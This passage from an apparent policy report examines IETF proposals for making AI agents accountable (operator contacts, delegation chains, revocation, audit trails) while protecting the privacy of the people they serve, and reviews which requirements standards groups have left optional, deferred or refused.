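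The technical part of this reply is sound, but the commercial part isn't very reassuring. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* reports that to join Cloudflare's list, an operator must apply, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes entries when their traffic goes quiet. An archivist who visits a few sites twice a year would struggle to qualify. The freedom to write another registry doesn't help much if site owners leave their provider's default list switched on. At the November meeting, John Levine compared the problem to email. Anyone may run a mail server, but a few large providers largely decide whether its messages reach an inbox.

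Nottingham notes that a bot that looks like an ordinary browser will probably still be able to check prices. Consumer Reports can rely on this only as long as sites admit unsigned browsers. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is either automated or human. But their draft also lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, which a person using an ordinary browser can't supply.

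### Wording to propose

A participant could reasonably ask the group for this:

> An operator that signs requests MUST publish contact details for someone who can stop the agent. If an organisation runs the agent, the operator MUST also publish the organisation's name. A signature on a request that submits data MUST cover the method, the full address and the body. A site MUST stop accepting a key within one hour of the key's removal from the directory, or within 24 hours if the site cannot reach the directory. A site MUST NOT treat a missing signature as evidence that a visitor is automated or malicious, and MUST NOT make a signature the only way to read its public pages.

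Providing the contact places almost no burden on an honest operator. A hobbyist could give a role address instead of a name, and someone who needs anonymity could decline to sign. A tester could check the contact by writing to it and timing the reply.

The one-hour limit also puts little load on a company's servers. If a million sites each fetched the company's directory once an hour, it would answer about 280 requests a second for a file of perhaps a kilobyte. The 24-hour allowance protects honest operators during an outage and limits how long a thief could benefit from one.

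Signing the body of a request takes more work, because the agent has to prepare everything it sends before it can sign. The rule applies only to requests that submit data, so it would not affect crawlers that only fetch pages.

Sites will resist the last sentence most, because it limits what they may do with their own pages. They could still slow down or block abusive visitors, signed or not. Outside researchers could check whether sites comply by visiting a sample of them with ordinary browsers and with accessibility tools, before and after the sites adopt the scheme, and comparing how often each site refuses access.

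The contact rule belongs in the card draft, and the rules on keys and the signed parts of a request belong in the protocol. The rule on visitors that send unsigned requests could go in the overdue operations document, where the charter already includes a commitment to consider the openness of the web.

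## Can an agent be accountable without exposing the person it serves?

Most measures proposed so far add information to an agent's requests, such as a responsible party, a delegation chain, spending limits and a trace identifier. This information could also let every company Ana's agents deal with recognise her and work out what she is trying to do.

Flanagan (2026) raised this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included the BoF on audit trails. Someone watching a person's ordinary browsing might learn that she visited several airlines' sites. In Flanagan's example, someone watching her agent might learn that she wants a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An agent's requests can reveal a person's purposes,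 her limits and the decisions she is willing to hand over, and no company involved necessarily needs all of this information.

### What a booking gives away

Suppose Ana is going to Lisbon for a job interview and needs a fridge in her hotel room for her medicine. The hotel has to know about the fridge, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it can learn much more if it also receives the identifiers that link audit records. The trace identifier reveals that the booking belongs to a larger task, and roughly how large. The delegation chain lists everyone who took part earlier, by name or pseudonym, so if a recruiter's agent arranged the trip, the hotel can guess why Ana is coming. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider this a practical concern, because people already use similar traces from ordinary software to profile accounts and to scout out systems before an attack.

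The proposal also includes an optional search tool that could find audit records by principal. The tool would have privacy controls, but anyone who got past them could list everything Ana's agents had done.

Her spending limit is sensitive too. If a hotel can see from her token that she will pay up to 400 euros, it has less reason to offer her the room at 260.

All this gets worse if Ana has the same identifier everywhere. The hotel, a pharmacy, a recruiter and a landlord could each sell their records to a data broker, which could combine them into a history of her year. Signed records are also stronger evidence than a browsing history. Ana can say that someone else used her laptop to look at job advertisements, but she would find it harder to deny a signed instruction to apply for a job. Not everyone can avoid the problem by doing without an agent. One of Flanagan's examples is a person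 who needs help with websites because of a disability.

In the white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South accepts that the traceability that auditors need can also be used to track people across domains. But this risk doesn't rule out accountability. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and points out that a service can verify an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

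### A different name at each company

Ana's identity provider, the service where she logs in, can give each company a different pseudonym for her. One way to compute it is:

```
pseudonym = HMAC(secret key, account number + company's address)
```

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key. The hotel gets the same pseudonym every time Ana returns, so it can remember her preferences or ban her. The airline gets an unrelated one, and without the key the two companies can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a customer.

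South and colleagues warn that an identity provider such as Google or Facebook, which handles sign-ins for many services, could track a person's agents across all of them. They suggest using pseudonyms and sharing fewer logs, though this would make the system more complex. A provider that computes the pseudonyms can also link them back to the same person. They also suggest separate credentials for different parts of life, such as one for a work assistant and one for a personal assistant. That would keep an employee's job search out of the employer's systems, provided the employee gave the task to the personal assistant.

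A pseudonym protects Ana only if nothing else in the request identifies her. If her agent gives the hotel and the airline the same email address, card number or trace identifier, the two companies can match their records anyway.

### Hiding the chain at the border

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the delegation chain with an opaque reference when a request leaves its systems. The travel company would send the hotel a reference such as `ref-81c2` and keep a table linking it to Ana. The hotel would see only the travel company and the reference, while the travel company would still see the full chain. An auditor would have to ask the travel company who was behind the reference, and couldn't identify Ana if the company had lost the table or gone out of business.

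The idea comes from the IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026), in which a gateway replaces the name of an internal program with the name of the whole service, so that outsiders can't learn how a company has laid out its systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz extend this protection to everyone in the chain. But they also want an auditing service on either side of a border to understand a delegation without access to the other side's systems. With an opaque reference, the hotel's auditor could see that somebody had delegated the booking but not who.

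They also suggest encrypting the trace identifier so that only a named auditor can read it. The travel agent encrypts it with the auditor's public key, so the hotel and the airline store text they can't read. If there is a dispute, the auditor decrypts both copies and sees that they belong to the same trip.

The travel agent has to encrypt the identifier afresh for each company. If both received the same encrypted text, they could use it to match their records without being able to read it. Having every server copy the identifier unchanged is convenient for an audit trail, but that rule would need an exception when the identifier passes from one company to another. The companies also have to agree on an auditor beforehand, and anyone who steals the auditor's key can link every trail encrypted with it.

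### Proving one fact at a time

Selective disclosure lets Ana's agent show only part of a signed credential. In one common method, the issuer hashes each statement about her together with a random value, then signs the list of hashes. To show that she is over 18, the agent reveals that statement and its random value, and the hotel checks that their hash is on the signed list. The hotel doesn't learn her address or date of birth.

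South and colleagues consider this an advantage of W3C Verifiable Credentials, a standard format for signed statements, over a single login provider. But developers would have to rebuild the renewal and revocation support that login systems already have. If Ana's agent shows the same signed list to several companies, the list can also act as an identifier, so the agent needs a fresh copy for each company.

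A zero-knowledge proof lets the hotel verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a proof of concept that ties an agent and a specific request to a policy while hiding private details. Ana's agent could use such a proof to show that a 260-euro booking is within her limit without revealing the limit.

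The agent would have to be careful about when it gave the proof, though. If the hotel could request a proof for any price it chose, it could find a spending limit between 1 and 512 euros in nine requests by halving the range each time.

Anonymous credentials let an agent prove that it has a right, such as access to a site, without identifying anyone. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, describe a design that might work for Ana like this:

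1. Her bank, which knows her, gives her software an endorsement.
2. Her software redeems the endorsement with whoever controls access to the hotel's site. This gatekeeper learns that one of the organisations it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one, and issues a credential.
3. Her agent presents the credential with a request. The gatekeeper learns only whether it passes a test, such as "fewer than five rooms on hold", and returns an updated credential for next time.

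Even if the bank and the gatekeeper work together, they can't use the credentials to link the endorsement to the visit, although Ana's network address or the timing of her requests might reveal who she is. If her agent breaks the rules, the gatekeeper can reduce what her credential allows, so Ana bears the consequences without the hotel learning her identity. This holds her accountable, but the only penalty is a loss of access, and the hotel can't bill her.

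The IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026) describes a simpler design, a credential that works a fixed number of times and whose uses cannot be linked to one another. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes using anonymous credentials to limit agents' traffic without compromising users' privacy. South cautions that such techniques are still hard to fit into existing identity standards and regulation.

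### A company that answers for Ana

The travel company could instead accept responsibility for its agents' bookings and keep Ana's identity to itself. The hotel's token would then name the company as the responsible party and identify Ana only by a pseudonym. If something went wrong, the hotel would claim against the company, which could pay and then decide whether to recover the money from Ana. The company could also switch off the agent without telling the hotel whose it was. If the token had only an opaque reference, the hotel would know whom to ask, but it's possible that nobody would have agreed to pay.

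Some organisations already keep similar records for their own software. Otsuka and colleagues cite guidance that every identity issued to software should have an "owner of record". The organisation can keep the owner's name in its register without including it in each request.

The table compares this arrangement with an anonymous credential. In both cases, the agent runs on the travel company's servers and has only placed a free hold on a room, so the hotel hasn't yet asked for a guest's name or card.

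| Who is looking | The travel company answers for Ana | The agent uses an anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | The hold, the travel company's name and a pseudonym for Ana | The hold, and the fact that a trusted organisation vouched for the visitor |
| Travel company | Ana's name and the whole trip | Ana's name and the whole trip |
| Auditor | The trip's records, under a pseudonym | The hotel's record of the hold, with nothing in the credential to link it to the rest of the trip |
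| Court | Ana's name, if it orders the travel company to disclose it | No name, unless other evidence leads to the travel company |

The travel company sees the same thing in both cases. Ana would have to run the agent on her own device to hide the trip from that company as well. Once she confirms the booking, the hotel will usually learn her name anyway, so the protection matters more at the dozens of other hotels where her agent only asked about prices.

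### Who else could get the name?

A company that keeps a table linking pseudonyms to people such as Ana is an obvious target. A government can compel it to disclose her name, an employee can take a bribe, and a thief can copy the whole table. The Drift thieves reached more than 700 organisations through one supplier. Stricter identity checks would make such a table more valuable, since it might then contain passport details rather than just email addresses.

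One defence is for the company that holds the pseudonyms to encrypt the names with a key that only an outside party, such as a notary, can use. A thief would then have to break into both, and a court would have to order both to cooperate. This doesn't work well for the travel company, which needs Ana's name for its ordinary business, but it could work for a separate identity service that rarely needs to look anyone up. Deleting the table once the time for complaints has passed is simpler and works for either.

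Anonymous credentials remove the table but give power to whoever vouches for people. Mozilla (2026) makes this complaint about Apple's Private Access Tokens, one-time tokens that let a device show a website it is genuine without linking its visits. The tokens protect privacy, but they depend on the manufacturer having overall control of the device. A site that required them would therefore exclude people who run software the manufacturer doesn't approve of. Schlesinger and colleagues try to avoid this by letting each gatekeeper trust many organisations, but they concede that large gatekeepers would still have an advantage because they see more of visitors' behaviour.

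### Punishing a visitor nobody can recognise

Rescorla and Barnes adapt this design for bots. They accept that anonymous credentials are incompatible with controls that depend on identifying the abuser. Their version supports limits on how many requests a bot makes, but not lists of banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour.

The gatekeeper normally changes a credential when the visitor presents it, and it can't link one visit to the next. If the night manager discovers at noon that yesterday's holds on forty rooms were false, the gatekeeper has no obvious way to apply the late complaint to the right credential. Ana would have a related problem if she wanted to cut off an agent that held one of her credentials. The hotel couldn't tell that credential from anyone else's, so she might have to wait until it expired or ran out of uses.

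Limits on the use of each credential help only if each person can get few credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues put the total number of requests a dishonest user can make at *X × E*, where *X* is the number of requests the user can make before losing a credential and *E* is the number of endorsements the user holds. If the hotel allows five holds per credential, a fraudster with eight endorsements can hold all forty rooms. Rescorla and Barnes add that a bot can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap and its standards are low.

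The gatekeeper could stop trusting an organisation that vouches for too many fraudsters, although this would also hurt the organisation's honest customers. But the design hides which organisation vouched for each visitor, so the gatekeeper would need a way to measure how much abuse comes through each organisation without revealing who vouched for whom. In the July 2026 draft, the section on this contains only a "TODO" and a pointer to techniques that might help.

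Anonymous credentials therefore suit agents that read pages or compare prices, where the main harm is too much traffic. They are a poor substitute for a company that takes responsibility for the agent when it spends money or changes records, because an injured party may want compensation.

### Whose court decides?

If the travel company must disclose Ana's name "on lawful request", local law determines which requests qualify. Suppose she is travelling for medical treatment that is legal in Portugal but a crime where she lives. If the travel company is based in her country, a prosecutor there could lawfully request the name behind the booking, using the same procedure as a hotel with a genuine grievance.

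The delegation chain may also run through several countries. If the travel company, Rooms and the hotel's payment company all hold Ana's name, someone who wants it can seek it in the country with the weakest protections. Ana is therefore safer if only one organisation holds her name, preferably one whose country she knows before she signs up.

Court orders are also slow and expensive, and few hotels would seek one over a 260-euro room. If disclosing the person's identity required an order and nobody else would pay the claim, victims with small losses would in practice have no remedy. This is another reason to have a company that settles ordinary claims itself.

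People harmed by an agent need to find someone who will remedy the harm. But everyone also has an interest in being able to use an agent to look for treatment, a job or a home without creating a record that an employer or a government can search. If a solvent company runs the agent, it can usually satisfy both interests by compensating the victim without naming its customer. These interests conflict most when an agent that someone runs on their own laptop does serious harm, because the victim may have no remedy unless somebody has a record of that person's name.

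### Traceable on due process, unlinkable by default

A participant could propose wording that serves both interests:

> An identity provider MUST give each service a different identifier for the same principal. An organisation that sends a trace identifier or delegation chain to another organisation MUST either encrypt it afresh for that recipient, so that only a named auditor can read it, or replace it with a new reference that only the sender can resolve. A request that spends money or changes data MUST name a party that answers for the action. This party may be an organisation that keeps the principal's identity confidential. That organisation MUST NOT disclose the identity unless the principal consents or an independent court orders disclosure for a specified action. It MUST tell the principal about the order as soon as the law allows, and MUST delete the link to the principal when it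 deletes the audit record. A service MUST NOT require an identifier that can be traced to a person before it lets an agent read public pages.

The person running an agent on a laptop could ask a bank or an identity service to keep their name on file and take responsibility for the agent. The service would probably charge for the risk or limit how much the agent could spend.

A standard can't override a court order, even an unfair one, and software can't determine whether a court is independent. The standard's wording can only limit what an order would obtain. A request must specify an action, so a prosecutor couldn't use this procedure to ask for every customer who had booked a room near a clinic. Under the deletion rule, there may also be nothing left to disclose after a year or so.

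The rules on identifiers are easy to test. A tester could run two services, have the same user's agent carry out a hundred tasks at each, and compare everything the services received. The test would fail if any value unique to that user appeared at both services. It wouldn't detect an operator that secretly kept its table of names, so a regulator would have to inspect for that.

The rule on pseudonyms belongs in the OAuth drafts that define tokens, and the rule on encryption belongs in the audit architecture. Kühlewind and Birkholz already describe both measures in the audit architecture, but only as things a deployment "can" or "could" do.

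## Which requirements have engineers resisted, and why?

Engineers have refused very few of these requirements outright. More often a group makes a requirement optional, leaves it out or says it belongs to another group. Anyone who wants to change a draft needs to know which happened, because they would have to rebut a refusal but might be able to fix an omission just by writing the missing paragraph.

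### Where each requirement stands

The table covers published standards, charters and adopted drafts in the three families, as well as the AUDIT proposal by Kühlewind and Birkholz, which has no formal standing. "Required" means the text uses MUST, and "optional" means it uses SHOULD or MAY. "Deferred" means the text leaves the matter to another standards group, and "omitted" means it doesn't deal with the matter. "Refused" means the text rules something out without assigning it to another group. The WIMSE entries rely on the July text of AIMS, the last version before adoption.

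| Family | Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Chain to a responsible person | Recording the chain optional; judging access by earlier actors refused |
| OAuth | Narrow authority that expires | Expiry required in the common token format, with no maximum; narrowing at an exchange optional |
| OAuth | Prompt revocation | Required for refresh tokens, optional for access tokens |
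| OAuth | Audit trails | Omitted |
| WIMSE | Chain to a responsible person | Optional, since an agent may act on its own behalf |
| WIMSE | Narrow authority that expires | Expiry required, a short lifetime optional |
| WIMSE | Prompt revocation | Subscribing to notices optional; acting on a notice required |
| WIMSE | Audit trails | Required within a company, optional across companies |
| Web Bot Auth | Chain to a responsible person | Authenticating users refused; contact details for the operator omitted from the adopted draft |
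| Web Bot Auth | Narrow authority that expires | Permissions omitted; a 24-hour limit on signatures optional |
| Web Bot Auth | Prompt revocation | Omitted |
| Web Bot Auth | Audit trails | Omitted |
| AUDIT | Chain to a responsible person | Deferred |
| AUDIT | Narrow authority that expires | Deferred |
| AUDIT | Prompt revocation | Recording a revocation proposed; enforcing it omitted |
| AUDIT | Audit trails | Record formats proposed; auditing policies refused |

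Only three entries record a refusal, each for a respectable reason. The OAuth rule stops a hotel from relying on names it receives secondhand. Web Bot Auth's exclusion protects people from tracking, although the early charter text treated the exclusion as temporary. AUDIT's backers didn't want engineers to write compliance rules.

The table doesn't list expired drafts as refusals. The draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka lapsed in February, but that alone doesn't show that anyone objected to it. The individual version of AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues, is marked "Expired & archived" on the IETF's page because the WIMSE group adopted the draft and renamed it.

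### The AUDIT proposal

Because AUDIT's whole purpose is accountability, it is the best test so far of whether the IETF wants such work. Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted their first architecture draft on 18 May 2026. The next day, Kühlewind asked the agent2agent mailing list for quick comments because BoF requests were due that Friday.

The first problem listed in the draft charter was "difficulty attributing actions to a specific user, agent instance, or delegation context". The planned outputs were an Informational architecture, standards for the contents of audit records, extensions to carry audit information in protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and deployment advice.

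Thomas Fossati replied that the proposal overlapped considerably with at least four existing groups. These were OAuth, WIMSE, RATS (which works on attestation) and SCITT (which designed the transparency log). Fossati called the overlap "both good and bad" and suggested showing them the proposal, according to Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The charter went to all four groups on 20 May, and drew these replies among others:

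- **OAuth and WIMSE.** Sweeney, whose product serves consumers' agents, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Kühlewind answered that the architecture should work with other authorization methods, but that composing delegation chains was out of scope.
- **SCITT.** Brooks (2026), of the company Business Cyber Guardian, asked how users, agents and services would assert their identities. Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on other groups' identifiers, and added a sentence to the charter to make this clear.
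- **RATS.** Sato (2026), who runs the Japanese company MyAuberge, offered a design in which a separate "kernel" signs the records, so that neither the agent nor its operator can suppress them. A regulator or a national AI safety institute could then check the agent's conduct against its rules.

None of these people opposed the work, and Sweeney and Sato wanted more of it, but Kühlewind's answers narrowed its scope. By the end of May, AUDIT was to record who was responsible for an agent's actions, and other groups were to define how to establish who that was.

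Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle, who gave a Microsoft address, as fellow proponents. The proposed chair was Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-author of AIMS. The IETF declined the request on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history. It may have done so because of overlap, because the charter was written in a few days, or because the agenda was filling up, but these are guesses. In June the IETF's *BOF Requests* page already listed three other approved requests about agents. A declined request can come back. The same page shows that the IETF declined a request on secure collaboration between agents, last revised in January, and had approved a successor by June.

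The second architecture draft, from September, focuses less on AI. The May charter included plans for an "Architecture for AI Agent Auditing", but Kühlewind and Birkholz now describe a "general purpose auditing system" with AI agents as its main use. They also state that the system doesn't manage sessions, which distinguishes it from another proposal the IETF discussed in July.

AUDIT had its BoF at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The 90-minute agenda set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. It gave five minutes each to Jonathan Rosenberg on end users, Warren Kumari on companies' cloud systems, and Nick Steele, another AIMS co-author, on auditing audio and text. The chairs were then to put questions to the room. In early December neither the minutes nor the answers were readily available, so it is unclear whether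 a working group will follow.

### What the room in Vienna supported

Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba presented the July proposal, agentproto, at its own BoF in Vienna. They wanted a protocol for keeping track of a task as several agents work on it, and a framework explaining how the protocol fits with existing work on identity, discovery and transport. In one of their examples, a business traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, and the cancellation has to reach the right agents at the right companies.

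The chairs asked for shows of hands, which don't bind the IETF. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these counts:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
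| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants favoured forming a working group by three to one but rejected its proposed scope by more than three to one. Although the question about forming a group referred to "this charter", many people presumably expected to fix the text afterwards.

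The 124 votes against the scope don't amount to a vote against accountability, because speakers wanted to change the scope in opposite directions. Brian Trammell wanted a smaller group that would define only the minimum set of new mechanisms. Arnaud Taddei wanted to drop the framework and concentrate on audio, video and text. Dingle suggested that the charter consider revocation, observing that it is easy to start a session and hard to revoke one, especially if the agent is no longer available. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter put agents' "behavioral security" entirely out of scope, and wanted the protocol to supply audit signals that would help applications detect misuse. (The minutes are still a draft, which a co-chair compiled with an AI system from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides, so the attributions are provisional.)

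The session ended with a plan for a new mailing list and more work on the charter.

### Does the work belong to another group?

Overlap is a sound objection to new protocols because two groups that define the same thing will probably define it differently. AIMS and McGuinness's draft already differ on whether `client_id` identifies the agent. Overlapping groups also need the same few experts. The AUDIT request named six related areas of work and gave a longer list of meetings that its key participants would need to attend, ending with "probably more...".

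But when every group defers to the others, a requirement can end up with no owner. Suppose the Lisbon hotel sends someone to the IETF to ask that every agent's token name a party that answers for it. The hotel's representative might hear the following:

1. At the agentproto BoF, Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, said that OAuth was expected to handle what an agent is and what it may do.
2. In August the IETF was reviewing a charter for DAWN, a proposed group on how agents find one another, which left out stable identifiers for agents. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, welcomed this because it left identity to other efforts. Eckel's comment, in the IETF (2026) record of the review, pointed to AIMS, "which itself points to OAuth for delegation mechanics".
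3. The WIMSE group, which has adopted AIMS, may not define personal identities under its charter.
4. AUDIT would use whatever identifiers the other groups supply.
5. The OAuth group's published standard can carry the name but doesn't require it. On that group's list, Lombardo of AWS thought each server should judge the risks for itself.

Each of these answers is reasonable, and nobody has refused outright to address lasting ownership of agents. At the IETF meeting in Vienna, Naveed Ihsanullah said that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is worth building only if somebody can identify who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would name lasting ownership as a missing piece or assume that someone else was covering it, and if so, where. Thomas Hardjono asked in the chat whether the framework would cover agent ownership so that lawyers could assign liability,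 and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The IETF minutes record no answer to either question.

A requirement can largely overcome the overlap objection if it has one named group define one field and the others only refer to it. The OAuth group would define the claim for a responsible party, AIMS would require it, and AUDIT would record it. No new group would be needed, and the OAuth group would have to accept or refuse the request instead of passing it on.

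### Are agents just programs?

Many engineers think existing standards already cover what agents need. Kasselman and colleagues built AIMS on this view. At the agentproto BoF, George Fletcher said the problem didn't feel specific to AI. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent would rebuild those protocols on a new IETF layer when they already track tasks and context at scale.

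The argument that existing mechanisms are good enough is mostly right. A token that names Ana, expires in an hour and lists two agents requires no new mechanism. But a mechanism can exist without anyone being required to use it. Token Exchange has been able to record a delegation chain since 2020 and still doesn't require anyone to record one. If the existing mechanisms are good enough, requiring their use should also be easier, so the argument partly supports firmer requirements.

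The objection is weaker where a task crosses between companies. Trammell said that agents are "just programs talking to each other", but also that the connections between them change unusually fast. Trammell noted in the chat that existing software already passes a trace identifier from one program to the next, which works in closed environments but not in open ones. Trammell therefore thought it might be worth standardising a shared identifier with simple rules for passing it on. Kathleen Moriarty went further, writing that OAuth had been found not to fit. Even AIMS includes identifying gaps among its stated aims.

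A requirement would attract less of this criticism if it didn't mention AI. Several people in Vienna complained that nobody had defined an agent, and any definition would encourage companies to argue that their product falls outside it. A rule could instead apply to any software that spends money, changes data or passes on authority for someone else. But this would also cover nightly scripts that companies have run for years without trouble, and their owners would have good reason to resist it, so it might be wise to start with new deployments.

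### Do policy and liability belong in a protocol?

AUDIT's draft charter promised technical building blocks and excluded "auditing policies or compliance frameworks". The exclusion reflects the principle that engineers at a voluntary standards body have no mandate to decide who pays when an agent books forty rooms that stay empty, or how long a company must keep evidence. The law on both questions differs between countries, so a protocol that fixed one answer would be wrong in many of them.

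This is a good reason to leave such decisions out of a protocol, but not to leave out the information that courts and regulators would need to make them. A field naming a responsible party doesn't determine whether that party is liable, just as an expiry field doesn't determine how long a token should last. A standard could require the field and let contracts or the law determine whose name goes in it.

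Leaving the field optional isn't neutral either, though it may have been meant to be. It lets a company conform to the standard while giving an injured party, such as the hotel's manager, nobody to contact.

The objection counts against some of the wording proposed earlier for audit trails and privacy. The 12-month minimum for keeping records and the conditions for disclosing Ana's name are policy choices. A regulator, a large customer or an industry code could impose both, and would be better placed to enforce them. Engineers would have less to object to if a proposal separated these rules from the technical requirements, but advocates would then also have to win support for the rules outside the IETF.

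### Who would build it?

The AUDIT request listed "Potentially logging frameworks like OpenTelemetry (TBD)" in the space for open-source projects implementing the work, so apparently no project had committed. In Vienna, 137 people offered to write or review drafts for agentproto and 42 offered to implement its protocols.

The second figure is less discouraging than it looks. The chairs added the question during the session, and only about half as many people answered it as answered the question about forming a group. Two independent products are enough to show that a protocol works between vendors, and 42 people could presumably produce more than that. But several of them may work for the same company, and raising a hand doesn't commit anyone to building a product. The question was also about the agentproto protocols, so the count doesn't show how many companies would add a responsible party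 to their tokens.

Stephen Farrell's version of the objection is harder to answer. Farrell expected authorization information to accumulate as a task passes from agent to agent. Farrell worried that this information would be very complicated and that no proof of concept showed anyone could handle it safely, and suggested that the group wait for others to build one before deciding which gaps to fill. Eliot Lear added that frameworks are risky, citing one that the IETF published but arguably nobody deployed.

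Farrell's caution applies most strongly to the ambitious parts of the earlier proposals, such as signed steps across several companies, a spending total that unrelated sellers share, and revocation that reaches every sub-agent within a minute. Researchers and vendors have built pieces of these, but mostly on their own software and without outside companies. The caution applies much less to a contact address or an end date on a grant.

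Waiting to standardize is also risky, because companies are already deploying agents on shared keys. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks with no common format and with security gaps caused by keys that any part of the system can use. Grace Rachmany saw this variety as early experimentation that a standard could cut short. They may both be right about different parts of the system.

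The best reply to Farrell would be a working demonstration. If a travel company, a booking agency and a hotel chain with separately written software could revoke one customer's grant and then reconstruct the trip from their records, Farrell's objection would be much weaker. A failed attempt would show the requirement's advocates which part of it to drop.

### Is resistance really about money?

Money probably played some part in the resistance, although there is no good evidence that it did. A hotel that turns away agents without a responsible party loses bookings, and a company that runs an authorization server would have to do more checks for the same fee. The mailing-list replies and the Vienna minutes record no objections on these grounds, but people seldom give such reasons in public, so the lack of objections proves little.

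The commercial interests visible on the lists mostly favour more traceability. Sweeney asked for a scope that would cover customers of Sweeney's own product, Brooks recommended an identifier scheme that Business Cyber Guardian already uses, and Sato offered four of Sato's own drafts. Their points may still be good. Sweeney is right that many shops have no OAuth server, whether or not that helps sell a product. If an employee of a large platform says that a check would be slow, that claim should also be judged on its merits.

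### How far should a requirement reach?

Some engineers want to limit the work to companies that already know one another. In the agent discovery discussion at the IETF's Vienna meeting, Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet "unsolvable" and wanted to confine the group to a single domain or organisation, where company directories already do something similar. Cullen Jennings thought the biggest problem with the charter was the phrase "within collaborating organizations", because people understood it differently. Jennings said they couldn't agree on a charter until they agreed on how wide a network they meant.

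Tracing an agent is a different problem from finding an unknown one, but both are much easier among companies that already trust one another, so a standards group may be tempted to limit its scope to those companies. That might help its members agree and finish quickly, but it could leave out cases such as a hotel receiving a booking from a stranger's agent.

Reece instead assumes that the two organisations generally have no agreement about the delegation in question. Reece's August draft therefore uses the more cautious SHOULD, not MUST, for the rule that each step in a delegation may only narrow authority.

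Careful drafting can reduce the need for exceptions. In Vienna, Justin Richer observed that attenuation often involves expanding rights within a limited scope, much as in Hardt's payment processor example. A rule that covers only the authority Ana delegated would allow that expansion.

### Objections that better wording can't remove

Three objections from earlier sections concern the requirements' purpose: the threat to Ana's privacy, the power of gatekeepers over the web, and the dependence of live revocation checks on an issuer that may be offline. Better drafting can limit each of these harms, but anyone who considers the remaining risk too high has reason to oppose the requirement itself.

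Civil-liberties advocates, who want fewer records, have raised two of the three. EFF and Gillmor object to identifying bots, and they would have similar reasons to distrust a rule that every agent carry a name. Some of the fullest proposals for traceability at the IETF, which call for more records, come from engineers at large companies. Kühlewind works for Ericsson, and people at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and other companies developed the signed delegation chains.

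The same person can also hold both positions. Rosomakho helped write AIMS, which recommends existing standards over new ones, but was also the proposed chair of a group that would create new standards. Jennings doubted that some uses of agents can be made reasonably secure today, but thought the IETF's rigour on privacy and security was a reason to do the work there. In the Vienna chat, Nicholas Jones sketched a scheme in which one company tells the next what a request is for and whether to trust it, without necessarily revealing who made it. That would be enough for a hotel to decide whether to accept a booking, but the hotel would still need someone to bill if it had to recover the cost of forty rooms.
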